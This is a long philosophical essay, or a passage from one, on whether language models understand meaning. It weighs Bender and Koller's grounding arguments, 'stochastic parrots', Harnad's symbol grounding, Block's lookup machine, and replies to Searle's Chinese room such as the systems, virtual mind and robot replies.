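The first uses the programming language Java. Programs are designed to be unambiguous, so a program's conventional meaning differs little from what its author meant. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. They imagine training a language model on all the correct Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The model gets only the code, with no machine to run it on and no sample inputs or outputs. Someone then gives the model a program and asks what the program will print.

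For the second test, the model trains on English text and on a huge collection of photographs that have no captions or any other link to the text. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs in it are jumping, or says "What a cute dog!" and asks it to point out the part that is cute.

Bender and Koller admit that both tests are ridiculous and "patently unfair", given the training, but they argue that this unfairness shows something is missing from what the model was trained on. Anyone who knows what Java programs mean can work out what they do, and anyone who knows English can answer questions about a picture.

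The photograph test is the more convincing of the two, because it is hard to see how the model could find out which patterns of colour go with the word "dog". It could try to match the structure of the text with the structure of the pictures, but whether enough structure is shared is again a matter for experiments. The Java test is weaker. Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether another piece gives the right result. A line in such a test might be:

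`assertEquals(5, add(2, 3))`

A unit test can specify that the function `add`, given 2 and 3, should return 5. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could learn the meaning of Java from such tests, but only if its developers have built it to identify and interpret them. They count that as partial grounding in addition to form.

The developers might not have to do anything. A model that learns to predict text has to predict the numbers in these lines too, and it will do better if it can work out what `add` does. Nobody needs to tell it that the lines are tests. If it can learn what `add` does this way, "all the Java code on GitHub" is not pure form in the sense that the argument needs, and the same may be true of much ordinary writing.

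### Systems that the argument exempts

Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only on text prediction, and they state that their argument covers only such systems. They allow that a system could learn meaning from text combined with photographs, sounds or other perceptual data, to the extent that the data reflects what people intend to communicate. They say much the same about records of interaction, such as dialogues marked to show whether the speakers achieved their goals.

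They also exempt systems trained further on certain labelled texts. In a reading comprehension exercise, someone has marked which answer goes with which passage, and in an entailment exercise, whether one sentence follows from another. These labels are also written symbols, but they show how pieces of text are related in meaning, and Bender and Koller accept that a good enough network might learn some aspects of meaning from them. They are less sure about "tl;dr" (too long; didn't read), which people online put before a short summary. Researchers had found that adding it to the end of a text could make a language model summarise the text. Bender and Koller write that one could say either that the model had learned to summarise without understanding or that "tl;dr" had given it a signal beyond pure form.

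Writers put "tl;dr" in their posts to mark a summary, without any thought of training a machine. People also define words, correct each other and explain what they meant, so a large collection of text already contains a lot of labelling. The argument applies to very few real language models if all of that counts as a signal beyond form. But if none of it does, it is unclear why labels added by a researcher should make a difference.

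Most of today's products fall under at least one exemption, because their makers train them on images together with text, on human ratings, and on code that a computer runs and checks. This doesn't prove that they have learned meaning, and Bender and Koller warn that systems with extra training may still be picking up accidental patterns. But anyone who applies the 2020 argument to a current chatbot has to explain why the extra training isn't enough.

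Bender and colleagues accept that a pure language model can learn something related to meaning, such as which words are similar. They describe what BERT learned as a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning, and they expect that language models might become important parts of a system that does understand.

Bender and Koller are less clear about what would count against their view. Some researchers had trained translation systems on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translations to learn from. Bender and Koller concede that if such a system became as accurate as one trained on real translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they immediately suggest that the result could instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. One could say the same about any task that a text-trained system masters. Anyone who always says this gives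 up the prediction that a lack of meaning will show in a test, and no performance could refute the claim that remains.

### How children learn words

Bender and Koller argue that children learn a language by interacting with other people, and especially through joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know that they do. This is their answer to people who believe that language models might learn meaning because children supposedly learn a language just by hearing it.

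One of the studies they cite, reported by the psychologist Dare Baldwin in 1995, tested how children aged 18 to 20 months learn a new word. Some heard a label for an object from a person who was attending to the object with them, and others heard it from someone behind a screen. Only the first group learned the label, so hearing the word was not enough.

Bender and Koller also cite research by Patricia Kuhl on babies raised with English. Those who had short sessions with a Mandarin speaker could afterward tell apart speech sounds that Mandarin distinguishes, but those who heard Mandarin on television or radio instead could not. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it either, according to a remark in a 1976 study.

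This is good evidence against the claim that children learn language by passive listening. It is weaker evidence about machines, as the Mandarin study shows. The babies in that study needed company to learn to tell speech sounds apart, which is a matter of form, and Bender and Koller agree that a machine can learn form from data alone. So what is necessary for a baby may not be necessary for a machine. The Dutch children also saw pictures on television and still did not learn German. If the same were true of machines, they would not gain much from having pictures added to text, yet Bender and Koller call adding pictures an exciting line of research.

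### Stochastic parrots

The phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance or probability) comes from a second paper, which Bender wrote with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The paper was well known before it came out because Gebru left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over it. Bender's web page *Stochastic Parrots* lists many of the news reports.

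Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) devoted most of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to topics other than meaning. They asked whether language models were getting too big. BERT, which their table dates to 2019, had 340 million adjustable numbers, and Google's Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.57 trillion. Bender and colleagues objected to how much energy and money such models required, and argued that the people most exposed to climate change were among the least likely to benefit.

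They also argued that a huge collection of text from the internet does not represent everyone. OpenAI had gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, a discussion site. A 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men. The makers of another collection had removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly related to sex. This removed pornography, but it would also have removed pages that gay and transgender people had written for each other. Models trained on such text repeat its prejudices. The four authors recommended collecting only as much text as a project can afford to document.

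These objections don't depend on whether the models understand anything. A machine that understood every word could still use too much electricity and repeat the prejudices of the people it learned from.

Bender and colleagues discuss meaning when they consider how people read a model's output, using an example from GPT-3. Two researchers had given the model a few questions and answers about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force, and then asked who led the group. GPT-3 produced a long, detailed biography of Dmitry Utkin, including a claim that he had held a seat in the Russian parliament since 2016, and the text reads as though somebody had looked this up.

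Bender and colleagues explain this impression by how people read. In conversation, people keep track of what the other person knows and wants. They do the same with a letter or a book, forming a rough idea of who wrote it and what the writer takes for granted, even if they know nothing about the person. They do this just as readily with machine output, although no writer is trying to tell them anything, so the coherence they find comes partly from them. Bender and colleagues conclude that a language model combines pieces of language according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

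This is a persuasive account of readers, and ELIZA is a clear example. But the fact that readers would find coherence in a text even if nothing had been meant by it does not show that nothing was meant. People interpret each other's letters in the same way, and the writers of those letters do mean something by them.

Bender and colleagues therefore need a separate argument about the machine. They write that a model's text is not based on communicative intent or on any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine cannot do so. This reason is strongest for communicative intent. Much of the training text does consist of people sharing thoughts with each other, but the model was not one of those people and had no thoughts of its own to share. The reason is much weaker for denying that the machine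 has a model of the world. Training to predict text might produce such a model because it helps with prediction, and researchers can look for it inside the network.

Their full definition also describes the model as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences it has observed. If "haphazardly" means without regard to truth, this restates the claim about meaning. If it means that the model reuses bits of its training text more or less at random, the description is wrong, because training pushes the probabilities towards continuations that fit all the preceding text.

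The paper adds a point about accountability to the 2020 argument. People can be held responsible for the truth of what they say, but machine text can enter a conversation without any person or organisation being answerable for it, as nobody was for the claim about Utkin's seat in parliament. Bender and colleagues think that accountability also helps to determine what words mean, and they use it to distinguish real communicative intent from a system that merely steers a model towards a topic or style. They suggest asking whether the system or the organisation that runs it is accountable for the truth of what it produces. The answer depends on institutions as much as on machines. If a company accepted legal responsibility for its chatbot's answers, somebody would be accountable even though the program had not changed.

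### The view since 2024

Bender has continued to hold this view and to use the phrase "stochastic parrots". In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, a December 2024 radio report, she described the phrase as a way to make vivid the idea that these systems do not understand.

Bender made a stronger claim in a November 2024 lecture. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. Neither of the two papers establishes this. Unlike the toy's answers, a language model's answers depend on the question, and training makes some far more likely than others. A system can be right much more often than chance without understanding.

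Bender and Hanna (2025), in *The AI Con*, brought the criticism to general readers. Alex Hanna is a former Google AI ethicist, and the book's main target is the marketing of AI. According to a review in the magazine Inside Story, they argue that even warnings about AI wiping out humanity promote the technology and distract from the harm it is doing now. They don't object to all automation. The newsletter Creative Good cites their example of the automatic blood-pressure monitor, which frees medical staff from a routine task so they can do more important work. The monitor understands nothing about blood pressure, so lack of understanding alone cannot be their objection to chatbots.

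Gebru has continued to combine the two strands of the 2021 paper. In a podcast interview with the journalist Gil Duran, she explained what language models are and criticised the environmental damage from data centres. According to *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she thinks these data centres are not really necessary.

Bender's more recent work pays a lot of attention to vocabulary. She argues that "artificial intelligence" does not name any coherent set of technologies (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object to describing these products in human terms. They write that such a system cannot "make up" facts, does not make "mistakes" and does not actually answer questions. Saying otherwise, they argue, can hide its limitations. The advice is sensible where a word suggests that a program tried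 to get something right. But the program's output can still be wrong, and people can count the errors whatever they call them.

In February 2026 Bender summarised both papers in a public lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*. She also argued that "the meaning is not in the text". In one of her examples, A wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks B if it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B thinks she should take the umbrella, and B replies, "I didn't say that." Everyone who knows English knows what "yes" means here, but A and B still have to settle what B has committed himself to. Bender concludes that communication is a joint activity, even when the writer and reader are far apart.

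She also discusses an objection from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, who in 2021 compared language models to deafblind people. He cited Helen Keller's writings to argue that people can develop concepts without any particular sense. Bender replies that the comparison dehumanises deafblind people by likening them to something plainly not human. Her reply objects to the comparison but does not answer his argument about concepts. The 2020 paper contains a better answer. Keller could touch things, and she learned her first words from a teacher who spelled them into her hand while they both attended to the same objects.

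The 2020 paper emphasised the data that a text-trained system lacked, some of which photographs or records of interaction might supply. In the lecture, Bender instead says that machines are not designed to be in relationships or to make meaning jointly with anyone. If meaning requires this, captions and photographs will not provide it, and the 2020 paper's exemptions matter much less. But the claim then needs a different defence, because it is no longer about what a system can learn from text.

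## What changed in the premises between 1980 and 2021

In 2020, Bender and Koller distinguished their own case from the Chinese room. The man in the room has only symbols to work with, but the programmers who wrote his rules may have known Chinese. Bender and Koller observed that with many recent language systems, the process that builds the system also has access only to form.

The two arguments differ on almost every other premise as well.

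| | Searle in 1980 | Bender and her co-authors in 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Any computer program | Systems trained only to predict text |
| Behaviour assumed | Perfect answers | Fluent answers, but bound to fail somewhere |
| What is missing | The brain's causal powers | A link from form to communicative intent |
| What would supply it | No program, with or without sensors; only a machine with powers equal to the brain's | Data that connects words with what people mean, such as pictures or records of interaction |
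| Conclusion | Running a program is not enough for a mind | Researchers should not claim that such systems understand, and people who read meaning into the output run risks |

Bender and Koller's definition of understanding mentions neither brains nor consciousness, so a system could in principle satisfy it and still lack what Searle thinks is missing. Their conclusion, that researchers should match their claims to their methods, is also more practical than Searle's, and someone with no interest in whether machines have minds can agree with it.

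### Accepting one argument and rejecting the other

A household robot controlled by a computer program might learn the word "cup" from pictures, from people who hold up cups and name them, and from dropping a few. Someone who accepts Bender and Koller's argument can say that this robot knows what "cup" means, because its training included much more than text. But they then have to reject Searle's argument, since he thought that adding cameras and arms to a program would not produce understanding.

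The opposite combination is just as consistent. A neuroscientist might believe that only a brain, or something with the same powers, can understand anything, and also think that Bender and Koller underestimate how much a system can work out from text. He would expect a program trained on enough text to give the islander excellent advice about the bear. He would agree with Bender and Koller that the program understood nothing, but reject their reason for saying so and their prediction that it would fail.

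Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, lists three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Anything that passes the Turing test can think.
2. Current language models pass the Turing test.
3. Current language models are stochastic parrots that do not think.

Searle rejected the claim that passing the Turing test implies thinking. Bender and Koller took no position on that claim in 2020, but they expected a system trained on text to fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

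In five-minute games, interrogators now judge a language model to be the human, over a real person, more often than not, which makes Bender and Koller's 2020 position harder to defend. Strictly, these games do not test their prediction, because the models have also had other kinds of training. Bender and Koller could also ask for a harder test, although they never said how sensitive a test has to be. But anyone who accepts that current models pass and still believes they do not think has to deny, as Searle did, that passing shows thinking.

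### Harnad's dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's article, supplied the step between the two arguments. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them. The words in a book mean something only because readers know what they stand for, and he thought the same was true of the symbols in a computer. His examples were the Chinese room and a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese.

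Harnad imagined learning Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, in which each string of symbols is defined by other strings. He called this difficult but did not rule it out, because scholars have deciphered ancient languages in much the same way, using their knowledge of a first language and of the world. He thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary. In a footnote, he added that having all of Chinese literature and every Chinese computer program would not help.

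Bender and Koller cite Harnad's dictionary example as showing that a non-speaker of Chinese cannot learn what Chinese words mean from definitions alone. This is a stronger claim than Harnad made about adults who already speak another language. The difference matters for the octopus, who has lived for years among rocks and fish. That experience makes him more like a scholar with an unknown script than like a language model, which starts with no experience at all. Decipherment also shows that a learner with enough prior knowledge can learn a lot about meaning from text. In the footnote about Chinese literature, Harnad asserts that a learner with no prior knowledge would learn nothing about meaning this way, but he offers no separate argument for this.

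His solution was to connect some words directly to the senses. A child sees many horses and learns which features distinguish them from mules and donkeys, and learns to recognise stripes in the same way. After that, a definition is enough for a new word:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from the definition "a horse with stripes". "Zebra" gets its connection to the world from "horse" and "stripes". Harnad thought the rest of the language could be built by combining words in this way.

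Harnad proposed neural networks as the mechanism for learning the features. These networks would work on sensory input, and he listed freedom from the grounding problem as one of their advantages over symbol systems. Later language models were also neural networks, but they worked on words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that the grounding problem Harnad posed for older symbolic programs has a counterpart for networks trained only on text. The problem now came from the type of data rather than the type of machine.

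Harnad agreed with Searle that handling symbols is not enough, but he replaced the brain's unspecified powers with grounding, which engineers could try to build. He also expected programs without grounding to make revealing mistakes. He described a program that answers questions about a scene sensibly until it fails to "know" that a telephone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Programmers could add a rule about telephones, but he thought there would always be another such blunder. Bender and Koller hold versions of both views, and they write that any language learner, human or machine, has to solve Harnad's problem.

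He did not think every useful program had to solve the grounding problem. In another footnote, he described it as a problem for people who want to model the mind. If an automated dictionary does its job, there is no reason to demand that its symbols mean anything to it.

### What Harnad says about language models

In *Language writ large* (posted in 2024, published in 2025), Harnad discusses the question in a long dialogue with GPT-4. He says that the model does not understand, and that nobody, himself included, understands how it can do what it does. Like a dictionary, GPT-4 lacks grounding, and its words depend on the people who wrote its training text just as a dictionary's words depend on the people who wrote it.

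A person can learn from text that GPT-4 produces. Harnad imagines a castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. The castaway can learn which ones are safe by trial and error or from someone's description, but the description helps only if the castaway already knows what words such as "red" and "spotted" refer to. GPT-4 could supply the description, and the castaway would understand it. But a description could not teach GPT-4 anything in this sense, because none of GPT-4's words is connected to anything in the world.

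Harnad and his colleagues have studied how many words would need a direct connection by treating a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word used in a definition to the word it defines. If "big" means "large" and "large" means "big", a learner has to learn one of them some other way. Longer circles run through the whole dictionary. They looked for the smallest set of words that breaks every circle, so that a person who knew these words could learn all the others from definitions. According to Harnad, this set contains only about 1,000 words. He warns that a child probably needs many more, because lexicographers write for adults who already know a lot.

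GPT-4's performance surprised Harnad. One of his guesses about the reason is that a very large collection of sentences may resemble, in its structure, what the sentences are about. "The cat is on the mat" looks nothing like a cat on a mat, but patterns across billions of sentences might reflect patterns in the world. Harnad presents this resemblance as compensating for the lack of grounding. It also weakens the dictionary example, in which a learner finds only one meaningless symbol after another. If text as a whole resembles the world in some respects, a learner can get information about the world from it, even if that does not amount to grounding.

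Harnad's tone was harsher by December 2025. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), he writes that language models pass the verbal Turing test by cheating, using a superhuman collection of crib notes written by people whose words are grounded. In 1990 he had expected ungrounded programs to keep making blunders that revealed their lack of grounding. He now accepts that they can pass but denies that passing counts, which puts him closer to Searle on this question than to Bender and Koller.

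### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block had already described a machine that, like a student with crib notes, only copies out answers that someone else worked out. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined programmers writing down every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. The programmers might base those replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

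The machine stores the whole list. When the judge types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with the three lines so far and prints the fourth line from one of them. The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since its programmers thought of everything it says, including any clever puns.

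Block also estimated how long the list would be. He supposed, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful English sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's test uses a hundred of them. That allows (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Nobody could build the machine, but Block wanted to refute the idea that intelligence simply is the capacity to reply sensibly, and an imaginary counterexample is enough for that.

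This explains why Bender and Koller write about memorising endless pairs of messages and replies. An octopus who knew no meanings could keep up the deception with a list like Block's. But Block's list is finite because his test stops after an hour. The islanders have no time limit, so the octopus would need an infinite list, and Bender and Koller conclude that he will be caught. (They cite Block's paper, but for what it says about ELIZA.)

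But the octopus can also generalise, and a language model cannot look up its replies in a complete list. Even the largest model in the 2021 paper, with about 10¹² adjustable numbers, could not store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. A model that replies sensibly to new messages must work out at least part of each reply. It could still do so by combining a lot of memorised text with shallow tricks. Block suggested making his machine smaller in a similar way, by combining stored conversations with ELIZA's methods.

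Block called the machine unintelligent because he thought its internal processing was far too simple, and that reason does not apply to every program. He wrote that a machine with general methods of learning and solving problems could have its own intelligence, even though people had designed it. Unlike Searle, he believes that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent. He would want to know how a language model produces its replies before deciding whether it is intelligent.

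### Whether the 2020 premise still holds

"Trained only on form" fairly described GPT-2, but most of the products people use in 2026 also learn from pictures, checked answers and the results of their own actions.

The clearest change is that a model can learn from whether the programs it writes pass tests. This gives it the information about inputs and outputs that was missing from Bender and Koller's Java test, and that information is data about meaning by their own definition. Pairing pictures with text likewise supplies the connection between them that was missing from their photograph test.

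Human ratings are a less certain case. Like the marks in the dialogues that Bender and Koller exempted from their argument, a rating records whether an answer suited somebody. But raters can also like a wrong answer, and then the model learns what pleases people.

Actions are a more promising way to connect words to what they refer to. A system that deletes a computer file and then finds it gone is dealing with the thing "file" refers to, even if it has never encountered a physical object such as a coconut.

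Harnad sets a stricter standard, requiring a robot that can do what people do with the things they talk about. He objects to accounts in which a learner merely receives input from things and names them, so training on pictures would not satisfy him. In 1990 he had concentrated on the senses and left movement aside, though he expected movement to matter just as much.

A system that learns to repair programs by trial and error has no body, but it does act on something, and the result corrects it. Whether it needs a body depends on why trial and error works. The castaway in Harnad's example learns about mushrooms because eating the wrong one makes him ill. Similarly, the system learns that a repair was wrong when the program crashes. Harnad's example is better evidence that a learner needs this kind of correction than that it needs a body.

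Harnad's work on dictionaries suggests that a system might ground a large vocabulary without having seen or handled most of what its words refer to, if about 1,000 words connected to the world can in principle support all the rest. He denies that language models have grounded even one such set of words. This denial is easier to defend for a system trained only on text than for one also trained on pictures and feedback from its actions.

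The new training therefore weakens the 2020 argument when it is used to deny that current products learn meaning. The argument may still be right about systems trained only on text. The 2021 paper's case that the machine has no model of the world relied partly on the same premise, so it is weaker too. The paper's warnings about readers are as strong as before, because people will read a purpose into fluent text whether or not the system that produced it was trained on photographs.

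Searle's argument still applies when a language model receives pictures and test results, because they reach it as numbers and the man in the room could do the same arithmetic on them. In a 1999 summary, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Searle wrote that "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have". Harnad agrees about programs that only exchange text but thinks the argument would not apply to a robot, since nobody can become a camera or an arm by following instructions. This is a version of the robot reply, which Searle rejected.

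Even a connection between words and things may fall short of what Searle was asking for. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that an internal state represents something when it carries information about that thing and has the right history of selection, for example when training preserves the state because the information is useful. They add that a system can have such states without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. On their view, a model's words could refer to real dogs and cups, but this would not settle whether the model understands them.

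### Fitting words as evidence

Searle, Harnad, Block and Bender disagree about brains, programs and training data, but they all hold that sensible replies do not prove understanding. Block's machine is the best argument for this because it doesn't depend on a theory of the brain or a premise about syntax. It shows that sensible replies can come from a process nobody would call understanding, but not whether a particular machine works that way.

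Block gives another example, which he had heard was true. A man called Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with white on one board and black on the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Anyone who watched only one game would think Jones was a brilliant player.

Jones's results would still be informative. By copying, he can win one game and lose the other, or draw both, but he cannot win both. If he beat both grandmasters, he would have to be doing something other than copying, though no one could tell what from the score. A language model's replies are similarly limited evidence. They can rule out a particular simple explanation, such as a stored list of conversations, without proving that the model understands what it prints.

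## The opposing view: a machine's words can have meaning

Anyone who thinks that a language model does more than Block's machine needs a theory of what gives words their meaning, and a reason to believe that the model meets its conditions. The two main theories are that meaning comes from how a system is organised inside, and that it comes from causal links between the system and the world. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state inside a computer might represent kiwis because of its connections to states that stand for "bird" and "flightless", or because of a suitable causal connection to the birds themselves. On either theory, it makes no difference whether the system consists of nerve cells or silicon.

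Searle answered an early version of each theory in 1980, and philosophers have since adapted both to language models. Many researchers share their conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### The systems reply

The man in the Chinese room has a ledger of rules, scratch paper, pencils and a store of Chinese symbols. According to the systems reply, he is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system understands the story. The philosopher Georges Rey compared the man to a computer's central processor, the component that carries out a program's instructions.

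Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and even work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he would still not know which Chinese word meant "hamburger". Searle concluded that the system could not understand Chinese either, because it was just a part of the man.

That last step doesn't follow, because part of a person can do things that the person can't. Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball. He says modules in the brain solve tensor equations to guide the catch, though few cricketers could solve one on paper. In the same way, something in Searle's head might understand Chinese even though Searle does not.

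Searle considered the idea that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, and replied that they are not even remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". But this describes what the man knows about the symbols. The dispute is over whether the Chinese subsystem knows any more than that, and the man can't settle it by reporting his own ignorance.

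Searle also argued that the systems reply implies that far too many things understand. We can describe a stomach as processing information, with food as its input, so the stomach, heart and liver might all understand something. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that any information processing is enough for understanding. A supporter of the systems reply can answer that understanding requires a kind of organisation that stomachs lack, but then has to say what kind.

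### Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, wrote a one-page response in April 1980, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (McCarthy, 1980). He gives the name Mr Hyde to the man who has memorised everything, and Dr Jekyll to the process the man carries out. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese. McCarthy contends that Jekyll does, "provided certain other conditions for understanding are met". In Stevenson's story the two take turns with one body, but here Hyde carries out a program that specifies Jekyll.

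Philosophers now call this the virtual mind reply. On this view, what understands is a new agent, distinct from the man, that exists because the program is running, whereas on the systems reply it is the man together with his papers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such agents to characters in a video game. One console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, so the characters' abilities can't simply be the console's.

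David Cole developed the reply by asking what the conversation in the room would be like. Schank's programs answered a few questions about restaurants, but a program that could talk about anything would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle's height or breakfast. If the program also answered questions in Korean, the one answering in Korean might have different memories and deny knowing any Chinese. Cole concludes that any understanding in the room would belong to someone other than Searle, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese does not show that there is no understanding in the room.

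Cole is right about this, but he has not shown that there is any understanding in the room. Block's machine could also tell you what Aunt Bertha had for breakfast. Searle objected that supporters of the systems reply believed in a second subsystem only because the man could pass the Turing test in Chinese, and whether that test is good enough was the point in dispute. This is also his best answer to the virtual mind reply. The physicist Roger Penrose adds that he finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany the man's work without affecting the man's consciousness. This argument is less persuasive, since people are unaware of most of what their brains do.

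Under either reply, the most that follows is that a model trained on text alone might understand. How the program came to exist is irrelevant, so training only on text doesn't rule out understanding, and adding pictures doesn't in itself help. Under the virtual mind reply, the question about a chatbot becomes whether the character in the conversation understands, rather than the computer or the list of numbers it uses.

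McCarthy did not list his "other conditions", but he said he would credit a machine with a belief when this is the best way to express what someone knows about the machine. For example, you can tell a child that holding a candle under a thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will correctly expect the heating to go off. Searle thought that any theory on which thermostats have beliefs was refuted by that fact. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1, which belong in the number system even though nobody would need a system just for them. His test can show when it is useful to talk of beliefs, but it does not explain why a particular belief is about the room.

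### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Conceptual role theory holds that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) used this theory to argue that language models probably already have an important part of what gives human concepts their meaning.

One of their examples is the postage stamp. Everyone can picture a typical one, but a country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or make them larger than a house for very large packages. Intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. You would recognise all of these as stamps even if you had never thought of them when you learned the word. Very roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. The word gets its meaning from its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". When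 credit cards became a new way to pay, people knew immediately that they could buy stamps with them.

Other expressions have no referent. San Francisco has no king, but people can work out that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio. Physics students can use the equation *f* = *m* · *a* without being able to say much about what force and mass ultimately are, because they know how force, mass and acceleration are related. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role that matters for some concepts but not others.

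The octopus in Bender and Koller's story would therefore know part of what "coconut" means. He wouldn't know what coconuts look like, but he would know other things about them, just as people knew a lot about water before they knew it was H₂O. A model trained only on text would be in the same position. Adding cameras or a body would enrich its concepts, but its words would already have some meaning.

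Bender and Koller had called it hopeless to reconstruct what people mean from text alone. Piantadosi and Hill reply that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can reconstruct. Physicists can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them, and people's concepts similarly produced the text. They also cite Norman Packard and colleagues, who showed in 1980 that a single series of measurements is sometimes enough to recover the geometry of a system with many dimensions. These cases show that such reconstruction is possible in principle. Whether it happens with language is a question for experiments, and Piantadosi and Hill say the answer lies in a model's internal states, not in its training data or design.

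Piantadosi and Hill say that Bender and Koller merely assume that reference is the key to meaning. This criticism is partly misdirected, because Bender and Koller defined meaning by communicative intent. Words without referents don't count against that definition, since a person can intend to convey something about an imaginary king. Piantadosi and Hill say less about intent. They think that a model's words express the conceptual roles in its internal states, and that large models probably plan what they produce in some implicit way.

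### Why relations may not be enough

The main objection to conceptual role theory is that relations between words don't determine what any of the words are about. Harnad's Chinese dictionary suggests this, and the mathematician Max Newman had given a more exact argument in 1928. Let *W* be a set of words and *R* a relation between them, such as the pairs of city names for which a text says that one city is north of the other. Now take any other set *D* with the same number of members, for example a set of pebbles. Match each word *w* with a different pebble *f*(*w*), and define a relation between the pebbles:

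*R*′ = {(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) : (*a*, *b*) ∈ *R*}

The pebbles now stand in the same pattern as the city names. We can do this with any objects if there are enough of them, so the pattern alone cannot make the words refer to cities.

A defender could reasonably object that *R*′ is an artificial relation, invented to fit, and that only real relations such as distance or direction should count. But then something other than more words has to connect "north of" with the real direction north. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue similarly that, because indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally consistent, it can't be luck if ours fits the world we live in. Something besides the network must have connected at least part of it to the world.

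Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment raises the same problem for a single word. Twin Earth is like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have connected "water" with rain, thirst and washing in the same way. Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Piantadosi and Hill write that people revised the reference of "water" when they discovered its composition. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, say that this kind of description is obviously wrong, because scientists discovered what water was without changing what the word meant. Mandelkern and Linzen seem to be right, since otherwise people before and after the discovery would have been talking about different things.

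Piantadosi and Hill can still say that reference is only one part of meaning and that the rest of the word's role is the same on both planets. For some words, the role may be the whole meaning. You can infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", but not from "it is cold or wet". Once you have mastered such inferences, there is little left to learn about "and" and "or", and Coelho Mollo and Millière make an exception for these words. So under conceptual role theory, a text-only model would grasp a lot of the meaning of "and" or "justice", but less of the meaning of "water".

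A defender of Searle would say that even this is too generous. The man in the room could memorise every connection between the Chinese words for stamp, letter and delivery without realising that they were about the post. If he eventually guessed from the pattern, he would be relying on his own experience of sending letters. A supporter of the theory can answer, as McCarthy would, that the man's own understanding is irrelevant. But that doesn't explain how the words came to be about the post. Piantadosi and Hill themselves say that text contains the right relations because people's concepts produced it, and this is a causal link of the kind the other main theory relies on.

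### The robot reply

Supporters of the robot reply proposed putting the computer in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. The robot would hammer nails, eat and drink, and learn what a hamburger is much as a child does. Searle remarked that they had conceded his main point by no longer claiming that thinking was only handling symbols.

Searle then put the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man now receives come from its camera, and some of those he hands out move its arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. He just looks up the camera's signals in the rules like any other symbols, so he understands no more than before.

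Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who had helped develop the theory that the mind is a kind of computer, defended the robot reply in 1980. He agreed with Searle that running the same program as a brain is not enough to have beliefs, but thought that a computer with the right causal connections to the world could have them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accused Searle of a fallacy for concluding from the failure of one connection, a little man in the robot's head, that none would work.

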